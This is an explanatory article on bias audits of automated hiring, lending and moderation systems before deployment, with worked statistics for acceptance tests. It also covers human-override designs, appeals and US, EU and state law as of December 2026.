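# Bias Audits of Automated Decisions Before Deployment: Acceptance Tests, Human Override and Appeals

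## What a bias audit, a human override and an appeal are

A bias audit is a test of whether a decision system puts some groups of people at a disadvantage. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, lenders to approve or decline loans, and online platforms to remove posts. In a pre-deployment audit, an organisation runs the test before using the system on real people. The acceptance criterion is the condition the system must meet to go live. Two other safeguards apply to individual cases once the system is running. A human override is a person's decision that departs from the system's output. An appeal is a request from someone affected by the decision for the organisation to look at the case again.

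Two companies usually stand behind one decision. The vendor builds the system, and the deployer (the employer, lender or platform) uses it.

### Three decisions, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a nurse applies for a hospital job after four years at home looking after a parent. The hospital uses software to score applications from 0 to 100 and rejects everyone below 60. She scores 54 because the vendor trained the model on past hires, few of whom had a gap in their employment.

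A test could have changed this before she applied. Suppose the hospital runs several thousand old applications through the software, finds that far fewer women than men reach 60, traces part of the difference to employment gaps and has the vendor remove that input. The nurse then scores 66 and gets an interview, without ever knowing about the change. Without the test, a recruiter who reads her application alongside the score can still override it. If nobody reads the application, she is rejected and can only appeal. In her appeal, she asks for a person to review the application and mentions that the software missed her nursing licence because she had uploaded it as a scan.

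A lender's model puts a self-employed borrower's chance of default at 9%, and the lender declines anyone above 8%. Lenders hold years of repayment records, so the audit can check whether past borrowers from one ethnic group defaulted less often than other borrowers with the same score, as well as comparing approval rates. If they did, the score overstates that group's risk, and the lender can correct it before launch. A loan officer who sees steady income in the bank statements can override the refusal. On appeal, the borrower can send a tax return showing that the lender used an old income figure.

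A social media post quotes a slur because its author is complaining that someone shouted it at her. The platform's software estimates a 93% chance that the post is hate speech, and it removes everything above 90%. A bias audit, which tests the software on posts that people have already labelled, would show how many harmless posts it removes from each community. A human override lets a moderator who sees the post before removal leave it up. An appeal can restore the post after removal, but if that takes five days, the conversation it was part of will be over.

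A test can lead to a change in the rule for everyone in the same position, but it will probably miss a single unreadable scan. An override or an appeal can resolve the problem with that scan, but it leaves the rule unchanged for the next applicant. Appeals also depend on the rejected person knowing what to contest. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022), a proposal by a coalition of civil society groups, would therefore require employers to identify the information that led to a rejection and let candidates correct it.

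### Unequal treatment and adverse impact

"Bias" covers two faults. Unequal treatment means the system treats two people differently because of the group they belong to. Adverse impact means a protected group has a substantially lower selection rate (the share of its members who get the favourable outcome), even if no one intended it.

Different kinds of bias need different tests. *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026) lists counterfactual testing, in which the tester varies a protected characteristic, or something that stands in for it, and checks whether the output changes. It also lists disparate-impact analysis, which compares results across groups. The nurse's case shows why one cannot replace the other. If the tester changes only her sex on the form, the score stays at 54, because a man with the same gap would lose the same points. The software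 passes that test. But if more women than men have such gaps, fewer women reach 60, and the comparison of groups reveals the difference. Software can also pass the group comparison but fail the counterfactual test. For example, software that marks down women for surgical posts and men for paediatric ones could produce equal totals while treating both unequally.

The distinction entered US law in 1971, through a case about a power station in North Carolina. Until 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers there only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. On the day the employment part of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began to require two aptitude tests, in addition to a high school diploma, for new staff in every department except Labor. The rules were the same for everyone, and the lower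 courts found no discriminatory purpose behind them, but their effects differed greatly by race. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Act also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. Adverse impact alone therefore did not settle a case. The Court added that the Act guarantees nobody a job and forbids preference for any group, minority or majority. Every later audit raises the same question of whether a practice with adverse impact is related to the job. If long employment gaps really did predict worse nursing, the hospital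 would have a defence for its 54, and someone would have to decide how good the evidence must be.

Credit law followed a few years later. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds in 1976, according to the encyclopedia article *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The Act's regulation borrowed an "effects test" from the employment cases, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in April 2026, as shown in its *12 CFR Part 1002*.

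In 1978 four federal agencies adopted common guidelines on employee selection. The agencies' commentary in the Federal Register (1978) states the guidelines' fundamental principle, that a policy with adverse impact is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. The guidelines also supplied the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) that compares each group's selection rate with 80% of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment statute, approved a rule rescinding the guidelines in December 2026, according to the personnel association SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Liability for adverse impact has always come from that statute rather than the guidelines.

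### Who carries out the audit

A vendor often knows the least about the people its model will score, even though it knows the model best. Contracts and technical barriers frequently keep vendors from their customers' data, so vendors mostly test on aggregated, public or synthetic data, as Gray and Rice explain. When a vendor finds no bias, that result applies to its test population, which may look little like the applicants at a particular hospital.

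The deployer can test the system as it will actually run, with its own cut-off and past applications. It can also have staff judge the same cases as the software and compare the results (shadow testing). But it usually cannot see inside the model. Gray and Rice suggest that vendors give deployers test access, and that contracts specify who shares what. Their advice is sensible, but they work for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, and their expert group included people from LinkedIn, Workday and other companies that sell such tools. They ask for testing "to the extent reasonably feasible" and leave the vendor and deployer to carry it out.

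An outside auditor has less reason to want the system to pass, provided the client cannot switch to a more lenient one. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposes that an enforcement agency license auditors and approve their methods, and that auditors be independent of every company that designed, built or used the system. Vendor and employer would share responsibility for having the audit done. The auditor would look for bias, check that the procedure measures what the job needs, and search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another method that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. The employer would then have to publish a summary. This would cost more than a vendor's in-house check and would need an agency willing to run the licensing.

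Researchers and journalists can also audit a system from outside, without the company's consent. They can submit invented cases and compare the results, but they cannot see the cut-off, the training data or the real applicants.

### From full automation to augmentation

How much an override or an appeal can achieve depends on where people take part in the process. Designs range from full automation, in which the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case, to augmentation, in which the system advises and a person decides. The table lists six designs in order of human involvement. Its hours are illustrative and assume that the software would advance 200 of 1,000 applications and reject the other 800, and that a person takes three minutes to read each one.

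| Design | Reading time | Errors that people can correct |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides alone | None | None |
| The system decides and people hear appeals | 2 hours, if 40 rejected applicants appeal | Wrongful rejections that the applicant contests |
| The system decides clear cases and refers uncertain ones | 7.5 hours, if it refers 150 | Wrongful rejections and approvals among the referred cases only |
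| A person must approve each rejection | 40 hours | Wrongful rejections, but no wrongful approvals |
| The system recommends and a person decides | 50 hours | Both kinds, if the person does more than follow the recommendation |
| A person judges first and then sees the score | 50 hours, plus a second look at disagreements | Both kinds, with less pull from the score |

Appeals take little work to run because applicants pick out the decisions to be reviewed. The number of appeals therefore leaves out people who don't know they can appeal or don't have time to, and nobody appeals an approval. For example, the author of a harmful post that the software left up has no reason to appeal, so the platform finds out only if someone else reports the post.

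Referring uncertain cases to a person works to the extent that the software's mistakes fall among the cases it scores near the cut-off. The nurse who scored 54, six points below the cut-off, would probably reach a recruiter, but an applicant who scored 15 because the software misread the whole file would not. Nor would members of a group that the model heavily undervalues, because their scores put them among the supposedly clear rejections that no person reviews.

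Requiring a person to approve each rejection protects applicants from wrongful rejection, the harm they feel most. It takes 40 of the 50 hours needed to review every decision, and it leaves approvals unchecked. If the software favours men by approving weak male candidates, a reviewer who sees only rejections can rescue some women but cannot reverse any undeserved approvals. For a lender, those approvals are loans that go bad. On a platform where a moderator must approve each removal, they are abusive posts that stay up.

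The two designs at the augmentation end take about the same time but differ in whether the reviewer sees the software's recommendation before or after judging the file. A reviewer who sees it first may follow it even when the file contradicts it, which is called automation bias. Judging first guards against this and records the reviewer's initial opinion, so the employer can count how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the score, and for which applicants. However, the software then no longer saves reviewers any reading. More human involvement also doesn't necessarily mean less bias. A recruiter who can rescue the nurse's application can also reject someone the software rightly advanced, and may do so more often for some groups than for others.

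Gray and Rice use a similar five-level scale, which runs from a person controlling every step to software acting within set limits under automated monitoring. They would allow action without human review only for matters that are low or moderate in risk, reversible and quick to correct. In their example, ranking job candidates belongs at the level where AI advises and humans decide.

That label can mislead, as they concede in a note, because an early screen that removes most applicants determines the outcome for those people, even if it comes long before the final offer. If a recruiter receives a ranking of 1,000 applicants and reads only the top 50, the decision is fully automated for the other 950, even though the employer may describe the process as augmentation.

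The hours can mislead in the same way. At ten seconds a file instead of three minutes, a person can "decide" all 1,000 applications in under three hours without any change to the design on paper. Gray and Rice hold that having a human "in the loop" does not by itself amount to oversight. Reviewers need the information, authority, ability and a genuine opportunity to question an output and overturn it. Even a few days' delay can matter, because a decision may no longer be reversible once the hospital has filled the post.

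### Why records from live systems bear on tests before launch

Few organisations publish their pre-deployment audits, partly out of legal caution. Gray and Rice note that companies in some jurisdictions will conduct these assessments under attorney-client privilege, which helps keep the results confidential. Most of what outsiders can learn about such tests therefore comes from systems already in use.

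Even a published pass is only a prediction that the system will behave on real people as it did on the test data. The prediction can fail if the applicants differ from the test set, or if the employer moves the cut-off from 60 to 70 because too many people apply. Systems built on large language models are harder to predict because they can give the same application different results on different runs. A test of the software alone also covers only designs in which the software makes the final decision. Where a person decides, the outcome also depends on which recommendations that person accepts, and running old applications through the model can't show that.

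The Supreme Court of the United States decided Griggs on evidence of this sort. Duke Power had adopted its requirements without studying whether they predicted good work. A vice president testified that the company thought they would improve the workforce generally. But the Court noted that employees who had never met the requirements were doing their jobs satisfactorily. Among white staff promoted between July 1965 and November 1966, the share without a diploma was almost the same as in the white workforce as a whole.

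Live records, however, don't show how rejected applicants would have done. Duke Power could observe employees without diplomas because it had hired them before the rule existed. But a lender that declines a borrower doesn't learn whether he would have repaid, and a hospital doesn't learn how well the nurses it chose not to hire would have worked. An organization eventually sees the effects of wrongful approvals in its accounts, but it misses most wrongful rejections unless someone appeals or an auditor looks for them.

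A bad result after deployment does not prove that the original test was careless, because the system may have changed since. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommends that auditors return at least once a year to repeat most of the pre-deployment audit, using real performance data and candidates' feedback, and to examine every change to the procedure or the job since their last visit.

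## How an acceptance test is calculated

Most audits of hiring software compare the groups' selection rates by calculating an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If software advances 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of adverse impact.

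The four-fifths rule allowed exceptions even before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) decided to rescind the guidelines. The EEOC (2024) said agencies would "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and would generally not treat a higher ratio that way. A smaller gap could still count if it was both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer had discouraged one group from applying, since people who never applied don't appear in a selection rate. A larger gap might not count if it rested on small numbers, or if a recruiting drive had brought in an unusual pool of minority or female candidates. The EEOC said, in a statement quoted by the National Law Review, that the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. An organisation that writes its own acceptance criterion can also keep using 0.8, but it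 then has to make its own case for that number.

### Whether the gap could be chance

The impact ratio ignores how many people it rests on. Auditors therefore often add a two-sample z-test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would produce if both groups had the same true selection rate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If there is no true gap, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, and statisticians call a result outside that range significant.

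Suppose a call centre's software selects 600 of 1,000 men and 45 of 100 women. The combined rate is 645 ÷ 1,100, or 58.6%. The formula then gives an expected chance variation of about 5.2 percentage points. The observed gap is 15 points, so z is about 2.9. The impact ratio is 0.75, and both tests flag the software.

A small clinic's software selects 18 of 30 men and 14 of 30 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.78, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but z is only about 1.0. If the software had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.83.

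At a national retailer, the software selects 60% of 10,000 men and 57% of 10,000 women. The ratio of 0.95 passes comfortably, but z is about 4.3, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The retailer has selected 300 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate. Deciding whether that shortfall is practically significant requires judgement, because neither formula measures it.

*Bias audit laws* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2024) points out that the four-fifths rule is unreliable in small samples and can contradict the significance test, which US courts sometimes prefer. One solution is to require both, as *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) does by counting adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. By that standard, the call centre shows adverse impact, but the clinic and the retailer don't.

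### Requiring evidence that the gap is small

The clinic's result is weak evidence because the test was so small. Even if the clinic's software favoured men as strongly as the call centre's, with true rates of 60% and 45%, a test on 30 men and 30 women would produce a significant z only about one time in five. A non-significant result from such a small test therefore doesn't show that there is no gap. If the acceptance criterion is "no significant difference", a vendor can improve its chances of passing by testing fewer people.

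An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The software passes only if the data rule out a large gap. In this setting, the auditor calculates a lower confidence bound for the impact ratio and requires it to exceed 0.8:

lower bound = ratio × exp(−1.645 × √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)])

The factor 1.645 makes this a one-sided 5% test, so software with a true ratio of 0.8 or worse will pass at most about 5% of the time. The clinic and the call centre fail, and the retailer passes.

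| Employer | Impact ratio | z | Lower bound of the ratio | Flagged by ratio and z together | Passes the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 0.75 | 2.9 | 0.62 | Yes | No |
| Clinic | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.52 | No | No |
| Retailer | 0.95 | 4.3 | 0.93 | No | Yes |

Testing the lower bound requires a larger sample. For software with no true gap to pass 80% of the time, the auditor needs about 166 people per group if the software selects 60% of them, and about 2,240 per group if it selects 10%. The sizes differ because the precision of the ratio depends mostly on how many people the software selects, and at a 10% selection rate, 166 applicants yield only about 17 selections. With 30 people per group and a 60% selection rate, the software fails even if it selects the same number from each group, because the lower bound is 0.71.

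These figures assume that the auditor names the comparison group in advance. If the auditor divides by the rate of whichever group has the higher selection rate, chance alone lowers the ratio below 1, and the number of people needed per group at a 60% selection rate rises from 166 to about 230. A tool with a small true gap also needs a larger sample. With 166 people per group, a tool with a true ratio of 0.9 would pass only about a third of the time.

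A small employer could reasonably object that it would have to reject fair software just because it had too few applicants. It is better to record that result as "not enough data" than as a failure, and to allow limited use while people review the rejections. The significance test in effect treats the result as a pass, which leaves applicants to bear the risk that the software is biased.

The margin of 0.8 can also be criticised as too lenient, since it allows a group to lose nearly a fifth of its selections. An organisation can choose 0.9 instead, but at a 60% selection rate this raises the required sample from 166 people per group to about 740.

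### Pooled jobs and borrowed cut-offs

A large sample helps only if it represents the decisions that the software will make. The easiest way for a vendor to get a large sample is to combine jobs, which can hide bias completely. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The software selects 50% of women and 70% of men for the warehouse job, and 70% of women and 50% of men for the office job. Across both jobs, it selects 60% of each sex, so the impact ratio is 1. Within each job, the impact ratio for the disadvantaged sex is 0.71.

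Bommasani and colleagues make the same point with the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. They argue that the EEOC guidance was meant to find discrimination by a single employer, so an auditor of a vendor with many customers should analyse each position separately. In their data from the hiring vendor pymetrics, the aggregate results passed the four-fifths rule while individual positions failed it.

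Pooling jobs can also produce a gap between men and women when no single job has one. Suppose the software selects 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of sex. If four-fifths of the women apply for the second job and the rest for the first, and the men do the reverse, the software selects 32% of women and 68% of men overall. The pooled ratio is 0.47, although the ratio within each job is 1.

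New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of hiring software, lets vendors combine data from several employers. Hilliard and colleagues explain that one audit can then serve many customers. This is cheap for employers and helps those that have never used the tool. But Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position. Combining applications for one job over several years, or for the same job at similar employers, is easier to defend. The EEOC guidelines allowed both where an employer's own numbers were too small to be reliable.

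Those guidelines also in effect allowed results to be pooled across stages. If the whole selection process for a job showed no adverse impact, the agencies would not usually examine its parts. Software that screened out women could therefore escape attention if later interviews favoured them enough to offset the difference. The agencies presented this as enforcement discretion, with exceptions. The approach is a poor model for an acceptance test, which is meant to assess the software itself.

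The choice of cut-off needs as much care as the mix of jobs. For tools that give a score, New York has auditors count everyone above the median as a pass, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but 30% of the men and 10% of the women score above the hospital's cut-off. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 1 at the median but 0.33 at the hospital's cut-off.

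This also happens with real data. Hilliard and colleagues, who work for the AI governance company Holistic AI, describe a study of recruitment records that compared three thresholds. At the hiring company's own cut-off, Black candidates and candidates of two or more ethnicities had pass rates below four-fifths of the highest group's. When the median was the threshold, only Black candidates fell below four-fifths, and when the mean was used, neither group did. An auditor should test at the cut-off the employer plans to use, and at a few nearby values if the employer may change it.

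### Many jobs and small groups

If an employer tests 100 jobs separately and none has a true gap, about five will produce a significant z by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm is over 99%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 jobs, a gap then needs a z of about 3.5 instead of 1.96 to be significant. This makes false alarms rare, but it also detects fewer real gaps.

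Bommasani and colleagues use the milder Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the jobs flagged. Each job has a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if no true gap exists. For ten jobs, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with limits that rise from 0.005 to 0.050 in steps of 0.005. The auditor then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that job and every job before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.035, and the rest are above 0.2. The auditor would flag five jobs without a correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Bonferroni.

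Whether to apply the correction can matter a good deal. In the pymetrics data, it reduced the share of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the uncorrected count may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate the employers whose positions show adverse impact. In a test before launch, any correction that makes flags rarer also makes the software more likely to pass.

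The equivalence test avoids this if the software must pass in every job, since more tests then make a wrongful pass less likely. However, they also make fair software more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten unrelated jobs, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten. Raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 360 people per group in each job, instead of 166, at a 60% selection rate.

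Combining sex and ethnicity makes the groups smaller still, but it can show disparities that are hidden when each is analyzed separately. Suppose software selects 50% of white men, 70% of white women, 70% of Black men and 50% of Black women, with equal numbers in each group. Men and women both average 60%, and so do Black and white applicants. The impact ratio of 0.71 for Black women appears only when sex and ethnicity are combined.

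New York requires these intersectional comparisons. Its categories of two sexes and seven ethnic groups make at least 14 combinations, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, a group of 20 meets the 2% limit, even though a single decision changes its selection rate by five points. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor may drop a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a good test at most selection rates. Bommasani and colleagues leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who stated their race, a threshold they attribute to EEOC guidance. Thirty applicants are enough to calculate a ratio but, as the clinic showed, far too few to demonstrate that a gap is small.

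For a small group, the auditor can collect more years of data or recruit a panel of volunteers to take the assessment. If neither is possible, the auditor can still publish the ratio with its lower bound, so that readers can see how uncertain it is. If the auditor leaves the group out, readers may take the missing row as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The tests so far compare only selection rates. If the organisation later learns who repaid a loan or did well in a job, the auditor can also compare mistakes across groups. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes one such measure, the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap between groups in the share of deserving people who get the favourable outcome. A lender might also check whether approved borrowers from each group repay at the same rate.

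These goals can be incompatible. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan. The lender's model has the same error rates for both groups, approving 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Out of 1,000 people in group A, it approves 480 who would repay and 80 who would default. Out of 1,000 in group B, it approves 320 who would repay and 120 who would default. The approval rates are 56% and 44%, an impact ratio of 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule. Approvals are also less reliable for group B, where 73% of approved borrowers repay, compared with 86% in group A.

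The lender could relax or tighten the cut-off for group B alone. The table gives plausible results of doing so for a model of this quality.

| Aim of the policy for group B | Approved in B, per 1,000 | Impact ratio | Good risks approved (A, B) | Repayment among those approved (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 320 good, 120 bad | 0.79 | 80%, 80% | 86%, 73% |
| Equal approval rates | 360 good, 200 bad | 1.00 | 80%, 90% | 86%, 64% |
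| Equal repayment among those approved | 240 good, 40 bad | 0.50 | 80%, 60% | 86%, 86% |

Better cut-offs would not remove the conflict, because it follows from the arithmetic. Among approved borrowers, the odds of repayment equal the group's overall odds multiplied by the approval rate of good risks and divided by that of bad risks. With equal error rates, both groups have 80% of good risks and 20% of bad risks approved, so the multiplier is 80 ÷ 20 = 4 for each. Group A's odds rise from 3:2 to 6:1, and group B's from 2:3 to 8:3. If the groups start with different odds, the same multiplier leaves them with different odds.

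*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives this relation for yes-or-no predictions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It shows that no score can meet three conditions at once unless the groups have equal underlying rates or the prediction is perfect. The conditions are that a given score means the same probability in every group, that people who turn out well have the same average score in every group, and that people who turn out badly also have the same average score in every group.

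Neither proof shows which measure an organisation should use. An organisation can calculate the impact ratio without knowing who would have repaid, which helps because lenders observe repayment only for the people they approve. The ratio also doesn't depend on past outcomes being fair. If group B repaid less often because lenders had charged it higher interest, a model with equal error rates would preserve that disadvantage. But equalising approvals in the example means lending to 80 more people in group B who will default, and a default hurts the borrower too. Comparing error rates is most convincing where the outcome is well measured and the organisation didn't help to cause it.

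The organisation has to make this choice before seeing the results. Otherwise the lender in the example could truthfully announce that its model has identical error rates for both groups and leave out the 0.79.

The separate cut-offs in the table are also legally risky. Hilliard and colleagues note that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids changing scores by group membership in employment. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. An acceptance criterion should therefore rule out reaching 0.8 by giving each group its own cut-off. The vendor can instead keep one cut-off for everybody and drop an input or look for another model.

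### Wrongful removals in content moderation

The impact ratio works badly for online posts because platforms leave most posts up, which keeps the ratio near 1 even when one community suffers far more mistakes. The wrongful-removal rate is more useful. It is the number of harmless posts removed divided by all harmless posts, calculated for each dialect or language.

Suppose an auditor tests 2,000 harmless posts in each of two dialects, and the software removes 40 in the first and 100 in the second. The wrongful-removal rates are 2% and 5%, so speakers of the second dialect lose harmless posts 2.5 times as often. The difference has a z-score of about 5.2, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the software passes the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8, because it leaves up 98% and 95% of the harmless posts, a ratio of 0.97.

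A better criterion limits the size of the gap. For example, a platform could require the upper confidence bound of the gap to stay below one percentage point. If the true rate is 2% for both dialects, the test needs about 2,400 harmless posts per dialect for the software to pass 80% of the time.

The auditor has to draw the test posts from everything people publish, because a sample of removed posts can't be used to count the harmless ones that were left up. People who know the dialect should label the test posts. If the labellers mistake ordinary slang for abuse and the software makes the same mistake, the audit will record no error. The platform also needs to measure how much abuse the software misses, since software that removes nothing in a given language has a wrongful-removal rate of zero.

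### A sample acceptance criterion

A written criterion also has to cover what happens after a failure. If the vendor keeps submitting new versions, one will eventually pass by luck. If five unacceptable versions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. Retesting on the same applications is worse, because the vendor can tune the software to them.

A failed ratio also doesn't identify the people the software wronged. Barach proposes a counterfactual test that rescores every applicant with protected characteristics and their stand-ins set to the favoured group's values. A reviewer then starts with the decisions where the score changed most. On a census dataset in which a high income stood for being hired, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when decisions were chosen by group membership. That comparison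 makes the method look better than it is, because Barach counts rejected people as harmed only if the same rescoring would have advanced them. The method also misses any stand-in that nobody has listed. It is still a practical way to look for the cause of a failure before trying another version.

Finally, a small gap is not enough by itself. Software that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1, so the criterion must be paired with a test of whether the scores predict good work.

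The hospital that scores nurses from 0 to 100 might adopt the criterion below. It assumes that the software selects about 20% of applicants, and at that rate the test needs about 1,000 people per group.

> The hospital will use version 3.1 of the software for ward nursing posts, with a cut-off of 60, only if it meets the hospital's separate standard for predicting job performance and passes this test. The auditor scores all applications for these posts from the past two years, and may add applications for the same post at similar hospitals. The vendor must not have used any of them to build or adjust the software. The auditor compares sexes, ethnic groups and combinations of the two, and reports how many applicants did not state their sex or ethnicity. In each comparison, the reference is the group that the hospital selected most often in the year before the test, and the lower confidence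 bound of the impact ratio (one-sided, 95%) must exceed 0.8. If a group of 1,000 or more misses this margin, the software does not go live. The vendor may then submit one revised version, which the auditor tests on new applications. The revision may not use a different cut-off for any group. If a smaller group misses the margin, the auditor records "not enough data", and a recruiter reads every application that the software would reject until the group is large enough to test. Any change to the model, the cut-off or the post cancels the pass.

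## What the law requires of tests, reviewers and appeals

New York City, Colorado, California and the European Union all regulate automated decisions, but none sets a bias score that a system must reach before an organisation may use it. The hospital that demands a lower bound above 0.8 is following its own rule. The laws are more specific about how people review and contest decisions, though several of those duties haven't taken effect yet.

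| Law | Decisions it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | In force since 2023 |
| US Civil Rights Act, Title VII | Employment | In force, but the EEOC no longer pursues complaints based on adverse impact alone |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | In force, but its regulation no longer contains the effects test |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | In force since 2018 |
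| EU Digital Services Act | Posts and accounts on online platforms | In force for all platforms since 2024 |
| California employment discrimination regulations | Employment | In force since October 2025 |
| California privacy regulations | Employment, lending, housing, education and health care | Adopted, with duties on automated decisions from January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The same fields, plus insurance and government services | Enacted, effective January 1, 2027, with enforcement suspended |
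| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Hiring and credit scoring, among others | Enacted, due in December 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | A 2026 bill, not in force |

### Must anyone test, and is there a pass mark?

New York City comes closest to requiring a pre-deployment audit. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, but doesn't have to for age or disability. The employer must publish a summary of the results before using the tool and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

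Local Law 144 doesn't bar an employer from using a tool because of its audit result, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep the tool. The law fines employers for missing audits and notices, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. But the published ratio could help a rejected applicant who sues under another discrimination law, so an employer with a poor result has a reason to argue that Local Law 144 doesn't cover its tool.

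That argument is easy to make under the city's rules. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached on other grounds. An employer that weighs the score and the interview equally needs no audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them, and few have published an audit.

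Federal law has never required a bias test before launch, but it has given employers a reason to run one. In 1991 Congress wrote the job-relatedness defence from Griggs into Title VII. An applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, and can defeat the defence by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines also instruct employers to keep records of each procedure's impact by sex, race and ethnic group.

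In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise adverse-impact enforcement. The EEOC closed its remaining complaints based on adverse impact alone by the end of that September. The Justice Department's opinion and the EEOC's vote to rescind its guidelines followed in 2026. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they can no longer count on an agency to obtain the employer's data. The rescission also removes the instruction that employers keep impact records.

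Credit applicants have weaker legal grounds than job applicants for challenging adverse impact. Title VII describes adverse impact in its text, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not, and its regulation no longer does. A court could still read the Act more broadly than the CFPB does. Lenders may not treat applicants differently because of race or sex, and mortgage lenders are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted adverse-impact claims in 2015. But a company that offers car loans or credit cards now has much less reason under federal law to compare approval rates across groups before launching a model.

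California still gives employers an incentive to test, though testing is voluntary. Its employment regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated systems rather than creating new duties, as the law firm Seyfarth explains, and they cover software that only "facilitates" a human decision. In a discrimination case, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence, as are the test's quality, scope, date and results, and the employer's response to them. If an employer finds a problem and launches the system anyway, those results become evidence against it.

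Colorado's 2024 law would have gone further by requiring vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments, but it never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced it, and Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists both duties among those the legislature dropped. The new act requires notices, records and human review, but no bias test. A vendor must tell deployers about the tool's known limitations and risks, but if it has never tested for bias, it may have nothing to disclose about it.

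The EU AI Act of 2024 requires testing before launch, although lawmakers have postponed the duty from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act classes software for selecting job applicants and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to test such a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Article 10 also requires the provider to examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them.

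That is effectively an acceptance criterion, but the provider chooses the threshold. For hiring and credit systems, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor. A provider could therefore choose "no significant difference" as its threshold and test on only 30 people per group. A regulator could object that this threshold doesn't suit the system's purpose, but probably only after launch. Still, a lender that has committed in writing to comparing approval rates can't switch to comparing error rates when the results are bad.

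Article 27 also requires lenders to assess a high-risk credit system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, including which groups it could harm and what they will do if that harm occurs. Most private employers have no such duty.

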